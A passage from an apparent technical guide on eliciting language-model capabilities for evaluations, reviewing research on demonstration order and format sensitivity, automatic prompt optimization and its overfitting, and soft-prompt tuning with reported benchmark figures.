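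The individual answers in the demonstrations mattered much less. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones and tested six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores usually fell by no more than 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

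This fits the findings about label bias. The models seem to have relied more on which labels occur and how often than on which text had which label. An evaluator therefore can't assume from a good score that her demonstrations are free of mistakes. GPT-J was one exception, losing nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

Format has a separate effect. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and the separator after "Answer". They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B.

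An evaluator who compares two models in a single format may rank them wrongly. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the better style depends on the model even without demonstrations. They presented science questions in two styles, one with lettered options and one in which the model completes the question with the text of the answer. Falcon-7B scored 25.9% with the letters and 40.2% without them, while Mistral-7B scored 72.4% with them and 50.1% without.

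### Order and format in newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, repeated the order test on open models of up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and put each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. Part of this variation is chance, because two equally good prompts will still get different scores on 500 test items.

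That is far less than the swings in GPT-2 and early GPT-3, but large swings still occur. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% over random orders on the 14-topic task. When Li and colleagues chose the best of 128 orders on 1,000 development items, the model scored 63.7% on separate test items. Testing a single random order would typically have shown about half the score the model could reach. On grade-school math, the same procedure raised scores by between 0.3 and 4.4 points, depending on the model.

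Accuracy leveled off at about 250 development items, more than most tests of dangerous capabilities contain. The chosen orders also did not transfer to another dataset. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best order for MATH averaged 18.8%, a random order 14.8%, and the best order for grade-school math 14.5%. An evaluator who tunes the order on public tasks may therefore gain nothing on her private ones.

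Format still has a large effect in some newer models. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters between demonstrations and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was no less sensitive to the choice of character than the 8-billion one.

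GPT-4o scored 78.6% when "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when "?" did. The question mark was an extreme case, since the model's average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Telling a model which character separates the examples made it more robust, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid rules for extracting an answer with a language model that judged whether the answer was right. With the judge, scores varied much less between prompts and were higher on average, because the rules had rejected valid answers in unexpected forms. An evaluator who sees a large format effect should read some of the failed answers before concluding that the model couldn't do the task.

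Researchers disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls steadily with size within a model family, and sharply when the prompt goes from no demonstrations to one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews earlier work, concludes that sensitivity does not vanish with scale. Both can be true, since sensitivity may shrink and still be large enough to change a result. The direct repeats of the order and format tests covered mostly small open models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano, so they don't show how sensitive the largest current models are.

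### Hundreds of demonstrations

Newer models accept much longer prompts, which allows *many-shot prompting* with dozens to thousands of demonstrations. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes that researchers usually draw one random set and reuse it for every question. Drawing at random avoids fitting the set to a score, but the result still depends on which demonstrations were drawn and their order.

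On classification tasks, the order of demonstrations matters less as their number grows. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, confirmed this but found the opposite on reasoning tasks, where each demonstration includes a worked solution. They put the same demonstrations in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. On mathematics and detective stories, the variation grew as they added demonstrations, up to 128. Five orders give only a rough estimate of variation, but the trend held on a second sample of demonstrations.

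The effect of extra demonstrations also depended on the model. Models that answer without a separate stage of reasoning, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, often got worse at mathematics with more worked solutions. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, mostly improved. Qwen3-14B went from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry as the number of demonstrations rose from 16 to 128. With thinking switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 demonstrations.

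Chung and colleagues also tested choosing the demonstrations most similar to the question, a common method that requires no scoring. This worked for classifying bank customers' questions. On the reasoning tasks, the most similar demonstrations did worse than an unselected set, perhaps because problems that look alike can need different methods. Ordering demonstrations so that their content changed gradually worked better, with gains of up to 5.4 points on a math task with 64 demonstrations. This rule uses only the demonstrations' content, so the evaluator tests one order instead of picking the best-scoring of several.

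### When demonstrations lower the score

Recent studies often find that a strong model does as well or better without demonstrations. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), eight worked examples mostly failed to beat a prompt without any, and they mainly showed the model the expected form of the answer. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five reasoning models on a mathematics competition and on difficult science questions, and worked solutions lowered their scores. One of the five, a 32-billion-parameter model, had been trained partly on solutions in the same style.

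Chung and colleagues, by contrast, found gains for reasoning models, but they used different demonstrations. *From Harm to Help* put long reasoning traces in the prompt, while Chung and colleagues used the reference solutions that came with their datasets. They also measured the gain for Qwen3-14B by comparing 128 demonstrations with 16, so it doesn't show that 16 were better than none.

The same loss can occur on simple puzzles. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules. DeepSeek-R1 got every puzzle right without demonstrations and 88% to 98% right with them, depending on the rules. Under one set of rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 89% without demonstrations to 67% with them.

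Length is one likely cause. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding correct demonstrations helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below its level with no demonstrations. The paper attributes this to long prompts impairing reasoning and to demonstrations distracting the model from the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) supports the claim about long prompts. When extra material surrounded a hard mathematics problem, four models scored 9% to 15% lower, and models wrote up to 74% less reasoning about the same problem. Formatting errors can lower accuracy further. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found more of them in Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers with many demonstrations than with few.

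Leaving demonstrations out is still risky. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) includes a task on which GPT-4o scored 89% with demonstrations and 5% without. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports more typical effects for text classification. Four demonstrations usually improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3% and often improved those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%. But Qwen3-8B lost about 4% on one task, which the paper describes as possible overfitting to the demonstrations. Evaluators can't tell in advance whether demonstrations will help or hurt, so they should also test a prompt without them.

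### What to vary and how to report it

A single random prompt gives an unbiased result for that prompt, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on which demonstrations were drawn and their order. The evaluator should draw several sets of demonstrations and test each in several random orders on the same evaluation items. No demonstration may come from the evaluation set. In this invented example, she uses four sets in three orders each, on 50 evaluation items.

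| Demonstrations | First order | Second order | Third order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 62% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Set B | 54% | 50% | 58% | 54% |
| Set C | 66% | 60% | 66% | 64% |
| Set D | 56% | 64% | 54% | 58% |

She can report an average of 59% and a range of 50% to 66% over 12 random prompts, next to the score without demonstrations. But 50 items are too few to show that set C is better than set B. If all 12 prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 23 points on average. If the prompts shared half the variance of their errors, the difference would be about 16 points, which is what she found.

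The average is also uncertain, because all 12 scores come from the same 50 items. She should state the number of items and the sampling error as well as the spread between prompts. The range tends to widen as the number of prompts grows, so it means little unless she says how many she tried.

This design needs 600 answers from the model. If that is too many, she can draw a new random set and order for every item, which takes only 50 answers. This estimates the average over random prompts but no longer shows how much one prompt differs from another. For formats, Sclar and colleagues offer a search program that uses half its budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats for less than $10 per task on average.

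Apollo Research notes that safety evaluations often try to measure the most a model can do, which an average over random prompts underestimates. But the evaluator shouldn't report the 66% either, because it is the best of 12 scores on the evaluation items. She should use tuning items to choose the demonstrations and their order, then report that prompt's score on the evaluation items alongside the average and range for the random prompts.

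Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers list every prompt they considered and the rule they used to choose among them. They also want the stated number of examples to include every labeled item that influenced a choice. By that count, an evaluator who uses 100 tuning items to choose a prompt with eight demonstrations has used 108 examples.

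## Instructions written by automatic prompt optimization

An evaluator has to write instructions as well as choose demonstrations, and prompt optimization automates the writing. Because the optimizer writes new text, it can turn a coincidence in the tuning items into an explicit rule, which the model then applies to every new item.

### The optimization loop

Programs differ in their details, but most follow the same steps:

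1. The evaluator supplies a starting instruction, or a language model drafts one from a few examples.
2. The program runs the instruction on some tuning items and scores the answers.
3. A language model, the editor, reads the instruction and some of the failures and writes a new version.
4. The program scores the new version and keeps it if it does better.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the score stops rising or the budget runs out, then returns the best version.

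Details of individual examples enter the text at step 3, because the editor sees particular items and can copy from them. They can also enter at step 1 if a model drafts the first version from examples. Step 4 adds no text, but it keeps any rule that helps on the scored items, even if the rule doesn't hold elsewhere.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer whose editor sees three tuning items at a time. The editor is always prompted to include "niche and domain specific factual information" in the instruction, since the tested model may not have that information later. Including a fact helps when it applies to the whole task, but three items rarely show whether it does. GEPA therefore scores each promising rewrite on separate selection items that the editor never sees.

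An invented example shows what can go wrong. The task is to read a computer log and name the machine that an intruder entered first. The evaluator has 12 logs and starts with this instruction:

> Read the log and name the machine that the intruder entered first.

After several rounds, the program returns:

> Read the log and name the machine that the intruder entered first. List the successful logins in order of time before you answer. Ignore failed logins. If two machines are possible, choose the mail server.

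The score on the 12 logs rises from 7 to 11. The instructions to list the logins and ignore failed ones should help with any log. The mail server rule works only because the intruder came in through the mail server in ten of these 12 logs, and it will produce wrong answers where intruders usually get in another way. Selection items from the same company would probably share the pattern, so scoring the instructions on them wouldn't remove the rule.

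### Six examples per task

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, fitted instructions to six examples for each of 24 small language tasks, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Their program has no editor. It replaces one token at a time and looks for the prompt $p$ with the lowest value of

$$U(p) = -\ln P(p) - \sum_{i=1}^{6} \ln P(y_i \mid p, x_i)$$

The first term is large if $p$ is improbable text. The second is large if the model, given $p$ and the input $x_i$, assigns a low probability to the right answer $y_i$. The starting prompts came from an older method, in which a language model drafts instructions from some examples and the program picks one by its score on other examples.

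Average test accuracy rose from 60.04% to 63.23%, with gains on 13 tasks, losses on nine and no change on two. One task, naming the second letter of a word, accounted for 2.2 points of the 3.2-point average gain. The other 23 tasks gained only 1.0 point on average.

| Task | $U$ before and after (lower is better) | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the second letter of a word | 178 → 91 | 10% → 63% |
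| Judge whether two sentences use a word in the same way | 236 → 129 | 8% → 34% |
| Pick out the animals | 324 → 147 | 81% → 49% |
| Pick out words with a given first letter | 191 → 141 | 33% → 14% |
| Subtract two numbers | 86 → 72 | 100% → 100% |

The training objective improved on all five of these tasks, so monitoring it would not have revealed the losses. The objective used all six examples, which left none for checking the result.

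The starting prompt for the second-letter task asked for the second letter, then added that the user really wanted the penultimate one. The new prompt emphasized the second letter more but still mentioned the penultimate one. For the animal task, the new prompt included the phrase "4-5 characters", which Zhou and Ou think suited the six examples and failed on the rest. That is plausible, but the wording also changed in other ways, and they did not test the phrase separately.

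An evaluator can't reliably spot a bad prompt by reading it. The starting prompt for English-to-French translation had the direction backwards. The optimized prompt corrected this, but the score fell from 49% to 40%.

The term $-\ln P(p)$ favors plausible text, as the priors in PAC-Bayes bounds do. It did not prevent the loss on the animal task, perhaps because a rule about word length is ordinary English. Such a prior penalizes gibberish much more than it does a fluent but overly narrow rule.

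### A drop from 62% to 34%

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger loss. Singh wrote a version of GEPA and ran it with GPT-4o-mini on 30 training problems in multi-step arithmetic. On 50 test problems, the optimized prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs, compared with 62.4% for the unoptimized prompt. Singh attributes the loss to overfitting, arguing that a cluster of similar failures among so few problems pushed the prompt toward a narrow strategy.

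The training scores, which Singh gives for one of the runs, fit that explanation poorly.

| Prompt | 30 training problems (one run) | 50 test problems (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 33.3% | 62.4% |
| Optimized with GEPA | 40.0% | 34.0% |

The optimized prompt solved only 12 of the 30 training problems, two more than the prompt it replaced, whereas an overfitted prompt should do well on the problems used to optimize it. The optimized prompt's generalization gap is just 6 points. More surprisingly, the unoptimized prompt did 29 points worse on the training problems than on the test problems, although nobody had fitted it to either set.

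The training problems may have been much harder than the test problems, or the two sets may have been scored under different conditions. Elsewhere, Singh gives GPT-4o-mini's unoptimized accuracy as about 33%, without limiting that figure to the training problems. If it also applied to the test problems, GEPA would not have lowered accuracy on them. Singh also marks some training scores as needing verification, because a score of 41.7% is impossible on 30 problems.

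Broken output format could also have caused the 28-point loss. But the training score rose slightly, which counts against this explanation if both sets had the same scoring rules, because answers that the scoring program couldn't read should have lowered that score too. Singh does not report how many answers failed because of their format, so the cause of the loss is still unknown.

Format alone can produce a loss of that size. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for a harmful prompt and found one that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the instructions. It cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer.

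The loss also did not recur in Singh's other experiments. On logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts averaged 79.2%, the same as the unoptimized prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, they scored 71.1%, compared with about 70% before optimization. In the main experiment, a fixed prompt written for mathematics scored 70.0%, higher than every optimized prompt. An evaluator should therefore compare an optimized prompt with both a bare instruction and a good handwritten prompt.

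### Results with larger tuning sets

Agrawal and colleagues obtained much better results from GEPA, using more data. They kept separate items for feedback, selection and testing.

| Benchmark | Feedback / selection / test items | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 38.0% → 69.0% | 42.3% → 62.3% |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 46.3% → 51.7% | 35.3% → 52.3% |
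| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 111 / 111 / 221 | 78.6% → 94.5% | 80.8% → 91.9% |
| IFBench (obeying constraints on the answer) | 150 / 300 / 294 | 47.8% → 52.7% | 36.9% → 38.6% |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 each | 58.2% → 64.1% | 48.7% → 52.0% |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 45 / 45 / 30 | 49.3% → 59.3% | 27.3% → 32.0% |

All 12 scores rose on new items. Some of these elicitation gains are uncertain, especially on AIME, where 10 points correspond to three of the 30 questions.

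The prompt for HotpotQA also contains details from single examples. It includes advice to search for related documents that the first search missed, illustrated with a query about the population of Madeira. This detail did no visible harm, perhaps because it illustrates a general rule.

A selection set protects less against overfitting when the test items differ from it. The test constraints in IFBench appeared in neither the feedback nor the selection items. On this benchmark, a variant of GEPA that combined parts of different prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9% to 28.2%.

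Agrawal and colleagues also measured the gap between the best selection score and the test score. Earlier research had found that chosen demonstrations generalized better than optimized instructions, but the gap was smaller for GEPA's instructions than for prompts from MIPROv2, which optimizes both instructions and demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because newer models are better at following instructions and diagnosing their own failures, though they did not test this explanation.

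An earlier optimizer, OPRO, did not set aside validation items by default. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) reports that its training scores were often 5% to 20% higher than its test scores, though the test scores were still mostly above those of human-written prompts. When the researchers set validation items aside, scores on them rose and fell with the training scores. Overfitting does little harm to the choice of prompt if it inflates every candidate's score about equally. BayesPO's animal task shows that the inflation can be unequal, since the prompt that did better on the training objective performed much worse.

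*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the best selection score and the test score for six optimizers on eight sets of questions about images. Each optimizer ran for 20 steps with 150 training items and 150 selection items. Five of them (ProTeGi, OPRO, DSPy, TextGrad and REVOLVE) used only text. In the sixth, which Liu and colleagues designed, the editor also examined the images behind the failures and summarized the recurring causes. This optimizer had the smallest average gap. Questions about charts and radiology images were among those with large gaps.

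Part of any such gap is the winner's curse. Choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts with independent errors would add about 6.6 points at 75% accuracy on 150 items. The effect would be smaller for successive versions of one prompt.

The new optimizer also had the highest test accuracy, averaging 75.0% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the other five averaged between 62.3% and 72.0%. On a benchmark for reading text in photographs, TextGrad's prompt, which included an instruction to ignore any text the model could not verify visually, scored 63.8%, compared with 71.5% for the new optimizer's prompt, which included an instruction to read small text.

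Results can also vary greatly between runs. OPRO averaged 25.1% on chart questions over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28.4 points, while the other optimizers averaged 75% or more. An evaluator who runs an optimizer once may therefore mistake an unlucky run for a limit of the model.

### Long prompts with narrow rules

A prompt can do well on new items from the same source and still fail on a different version of the task. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this *prompt distributional overfitting* in *TextReg*. They define it as optimization that lowers the error on the tuning items while widening the performance gap between those items and items from a different distribution. They link it to prompts that grow long and fill up with narrow rules. In a counting task, a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables is narrow because it matters only when tomatoes appear, while "list each item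 before counting" applies broadly.

Fu and colleagues express the problem as

$$I(p) = C(p) \times (1 - \bar{s}(p))$$

where $C(p)$ is the length of the prompt in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules, from 0 for rules that never apply to 1 for rules that always do. A 40-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an $I$ of 4. A 350-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 has an $I$ of 210. Scope can't be measured directly, so TextReg never computes $I$. Instead, a language model judges whether an edit has made the rules narrower.

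The remedy adds three stages to the loop. First, a language model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for particular cases and matters of style, and discards the last two. It consults a record of earlier corrections, since a rule that recurs is more likely to be general. Second, the program checks the last edit. If the prompt grew by more than 20% or its rules became narrower, the program adds an instruction to make the prompt shorter or more general. Third, the editor rewrites the prompt using the remaining corrections and any such instruction, but corrections needed for the task take priority over brevity.

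Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on two kinds of three-object puzzle, then tested them on new three-object puzzles and on versions with five and seven objects. Each run used 36 training samples, plus 100 validation items for deciding which edits to accept. They compared their method with TextGrad and REVOLVE, two optimizers that lack its extra stages.

| Prompt | New three-object puzzles | Five- and seven-object puzzles |
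|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 87.8% | 53.3% |
| TextGrad | 91.0% | 53.2% |
| REVOLVE | 88.9% | 54.8% |
| TextReg | 88.8% | 60.2% |

TextGrad gained 3 points on similar puzzles and none on the harder ones, while TextReg gained 1 and 7 points respectively. The results for similar and harder puzzles aren't directly comparable, because the former come from the model used for tuning and the latter are averages over four other models.

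Part of TextGrad's weakness comes from tuning its prompt on one model and testing it on another. On one kind of seven-object puzzle, Llama-3-8B scored 38.0% with a TextGrad prompt tuned on a Qwen model, but 47.6% with one tuned on Llama-3-8B itself. TextReg's lead over TextGrad shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2. TextReg should therefore help less than the table suggests when an evaluator tunes prompts on the model being tested.

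### Comparing the remedies

Several experiments changed one part of the process and measured accuracy on test items. The effects are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ.

| Change to the process | Test | Accuracy without and with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop TextGrad after 9 steps instead of 12 | Seven-object puzzles, two models | 39.8% → 43.2% |
| Add a length penalty to TextGrad | Five- and seven-object puzzles, four models | 53.2% → 55.5% |
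| Let TextGrad write eight rewrites per step and pick one | Same puzzles and models | 53.2% → 57.9% |
| Use TextReg instead of TextGrad | Same puzzles and models | 53.2% → 60.2% |
| Combine image descriptions and errors into one summary before rewriting | Eight image benchmarks, one model | 72.8% → 75.0% |
| Build on a varied set of prompts instead of the top scorer | Four of the GEPA benchmarks, one model | 54.9% → 61.3% |

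Early stopping looks useful here, but step 9 can be identified as the place to stop only in hindsight. An evaluator would have to use a selection set to decide when to stop, and that set may not resemble the harder items. TextGrad's best prompt was only about 1 point better than the starting prompt, at 42.0%, so stopping early mostly avoided a loss.

Limiting prompt length helped less than judging the content of the rules. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens while their accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell. REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's (131 tokens versus 160) but scored lower on those puzzles (43.9% versus 47.0%). Short prompts can also contain narrow rules, as BayesPO's 20-token prompts did.

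Much of TextReg's advantage came from extra computation. It called the editor 174 times per run, while ordinary TextGrad called it 84 times. When TextGrad generated eight rewrites per step, it made 180 calls and closed two-thirds of the gap with TextReg. The same change made REVOLVE slightly worse on average, so a larger budget doesn't reliably help.

Showing the editor more failures at once should help it distinguish a recurring problem from a one-off error. Liu and colleagues' optimizer summarizes up to 30 failures per step. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.8% when the editor received the separate image descriptions without that summary, and to 72.2% when the program split the failures into groups first. These comparisons support pooling failures, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of failures, because every version could draw on the same training items.

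The evidence for likelihood priors is weaker. Zhou and Ou did not report a run without the prior, so the size of its effect is unknown. The benefit Madras and colleagues found may have been due to chance.

### When a few examples have been enough

Optimization has helped most when the starting prompt lacked something that nearly every item needed. This was true of the contradictory second-letter prompt and of HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 mini gained 31 points. The starting prompt for HotpotQA's second search listed only the fields to read and the fields to produce. The feedback identified the documents that the system had failed to find, so the editor could learn a general search strategy from a few failures at a time.

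Prompt optimization has less to gain when the starting prompt is good. When Fu and colleagues optimized a prompt for grade-school mathematics and rejected every edit that lowered the validation score, each optimizer accepted at most three of 12 edits. On three-object deduction puzzles, the starting prompt scored 91.0% and the best optimizer's prompt scored 92.2%.

The number of items used to choose among prompts also matters. GEPA used most of its budget to score candidate prompts rather than to produce feedback, and its selection sets had 45 to 300 items. Hu and Tang's results on TREC also support using a larger selection set.

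An evaluator with very few items can limit the damage by keeping the starting prompt as a candidate. If Zhou and Ou had kept the better of the two prompts for each task, the average would have been 66.5% instead of 63.2%. That figure is an upper limit because it relies on the test scores to choose the prompt. With a few extra examples per task, they would have made some of those choices correctly, and a drop as large as the one from 81% to 49% is among the easiest to catch.

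## Soft prompts fitted by gradient descent

Prompt optimizers can only choose among words. *Prompt tuning* removes this limit by using a *soft prompt*. Before a language model processes a text, it turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A soft prompt consists of extra lists of the same length, whose numbers need not match those of any word. The evaluator fits these numbers by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the error on the training examples.

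### How the fitting works

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the method with Google's T5 language models. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a number of vectors, $k$, and gives them starting values, such as random numbers or the embeddings of ordinary words.
2. The program turns a training input $x_i$ into embeddings and places the $k$ vectors before them.
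3. The frozen model reads the whole sequence and assigns a probability to the right answer $y_i$. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.05 at 95%.
4. The program works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each number of the soft prompt would affect the loss.
5. It changes the $k$ vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leaves the model's weights alone, and returns to step 2 with other examples.

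With $Q$ for the soft prompt and $n$ for the number of training examples, the program is looking for the $Q$ that minimizes

$$L(Q) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid Q, x_i)$$

Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, using 32 examples per step. To use the finished soft prompt, the evaluator places the same vectors before every new question.

### Why 16 labels are easy to fit

Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each give the program 81,920 numbers to adjust. Suppose the evaluator has 16 items with yes-or-no answers. For item $i$, let $m_i$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, so the model answers correctly when $m_i$ is positive. A small change $\Delta$ to the soft prompt changes $m_i$ by about $g_i \cdot \Delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of $m_i$. To raise each $m_i$ by a chosen amount $c_i$, the program needs a $\Delta$ with

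$$g_i \cdot \Delta = c_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 16$$

These 16 equations in 81,920 unknowns have infinitely many solutions unless some of the gradients are linear combinations of the others, as they would be if the same item appeared twice. The equations are just as easy to solve when the labels are random, in which case there is no rule that could carry over to new items. The calculation holds only for small changes, but training makes many small changes in a row.

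In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove that one can construct a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which a single soft vector sets the reply to every possible one-token input. The vector acts as a lookup table with one entry per token. Petrov and colleagues note that ordinary models don't work like this.

Counting candidates gives no useful guarantee here. If the computer stores each number in 16 bits, there are $2^{1,310,720}$ possible soft prompts, and the 95% margin on 30 items is about 12,300 percentage points, compared with 136 for a ten-token text prompt.

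The number of adjustable values in a soft prompt is a poor guide to how much it will overfit. Lester and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 150 vectors, using the full training sets of eight language tasks. Most of their models did much better with 20 vectors than with one, and more than 20 added little. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, did well with a single vector. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) likewise found no significant correlation between a soft prompt's length and its test accuracy on three tasks. Its soft prompts also consistently beat demonstrations.

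Soft prompts can also generalize from very few examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) fitted soft prompts of one to three vectors for a model that finds objects in images, using ten annotated images for each of 20 specialized domains, such as aerial photographs and medical scans. On held-out images, the soft prompts scored 14.2 on a 100-point scale, and handwritten instructions scored 11.3. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, also scored 14.2, but it had 174.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with an average of 7,168 for the soft prompts.

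### When to stop training

When a run overfits, the training loss typically keeps falling while accuracy on held-out items rises to a peak and then declines, so the peak can't be detected from the training loss. *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) plotted test accuracy for CoOp, a method that fits soft prompts for image classification. Accuracy improved over the first 10 passes through the training images and got worse from the 11th to the 50th.

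Early stopping means keeping the soft prompt from around the peak. As with text prompts, the evaluator needs separate selection items to find the peak, and a third set for the reported score. Lester and colleagues chose their checkpoints on the same development sets they used for their reported results, which are therefore probably a little too high.

With 24 labeled items, an evaluator might train on 16 and use the other eight to decide when to stop. Each of the eight is worth 12.5 points of accuracy, so measured accuracy will change in large jumps. The loss on those items is a better guide because it also reflects small changes in confidence. The evaluator could also use cross-validation to find the number of steps that works best on average, then train on all 24 items for that many steps.

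Results also depend on settings other than the stopping point. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists strong dependence on the learning rate (the size of each change) and on the starting values among the method's main problems. In the object-detection study, scores in this ten-image setting varied by 20% to 28% between runs that differed only in their random seed. Placing the vectors between the image and the text, instead of in the usual place at the front, raised the average score on a subset of the domains from 8.4 to 10.0.

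When the researchers used the test images to choose between two positions for each domain, the overall score rose from 14.2 to 14.7. Because that choice used information from the test set, they kept 14.2 as their main result.

### New classes and related tasks

Like optimized text prompts, soft prompts can fail on a slightly different version of the task. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoOp. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cathedral". CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with four trainable vectors and leaves the class name as text, so the same vectors can be used with class names that were not in the training set.

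Zhou and colleagues trained the vectors on 16 images per class, using only some of the classes in each dataset. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets.

| Prompt | New images of the trained classes | Images of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |

Compared with CLIP's handwritten prompts, CoOp scored 13 points higher on the trained classes and 11 points lower on the others, where it did worse on all 11 datasets. The contrast was largest in texture recognition, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 79.4% on the trained classes and fell from 59.9% to 41.2% on the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CoOp because the people who wrote CLIP's prompts had tuned them on test data from all the classes.

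Zhou and colleagues proposed CoCoOp as a remedy. A small network computes a vector from each picture, and the program adds it to the four context vectors, so the prompt adapts to the picture. Compared with CoOp, this lowered accuracy by 2 points on the trained classes but recovered most of the loss on the others. CoOp would have scored higher than CoCoOp on a held-out set drawn only from the trained classes.

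An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could under-elicit a model in the same way, by fitting a soft prompt to examples of break-ins through websites and then testing the model on other kinds of break-in.

Soft prompts have given better results in language models, at least with large training sets. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) compares soft prompts with full fine-tuning on transfer between two related tasks. After training on pairs of questions from the website Quora, the soft prompt recognized paraphrases in news sentences with 76.3% accuracy, and the fine-tuned model with 73.1%. In the other direction the scores were 75.4% and 74.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. Lester and Constant suggest that soft prompts overfit less because they have so few parameters. But CoOp overfits with only four vectors, so having few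 parameters does not prevent overfitting when the training examples cover too few kinds of case.

### Whether a soft prompt teaches the skill

If a model solves a task only after an evaluator has fitted a soft prompt, the training may have taught the model the skill instead of revealing it. Petrov and colleagues analyzed what *prefix-tuning* can change inside a frozen model. Prefix-tuning places trainable vectors at every layer of the network and can do everything that a soft prompt at the input can do, so its limits also apply to soft prompts.

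In each layer, a transformer decides how much attention each position pays to the others. The shares add up to 1, and the layer's output is a mixture weighted by them. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and $t_i$ the output at position $i$. If a single prefix vector takes the share $a_i$, then

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = (1 - a_i)\,t_i + a_i v$$

where $v$ depends only on the prefix. Suppose a word pays 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three other words, and the prefix takes half. The shares become 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6:3:1. The prefix can push the output in a fixed direction, but it can't make the word attend more to the third word than to the first. Fine-tuning can.

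Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers:

| Skills from the original training | New task | Accuracy after prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sort digits in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort up, sort down, add 1, add 2, with no sign of which is wanted | Do one of the four | 90% to 98% |
| The same four | Sort up, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Count how often each digit occurs | 1% |

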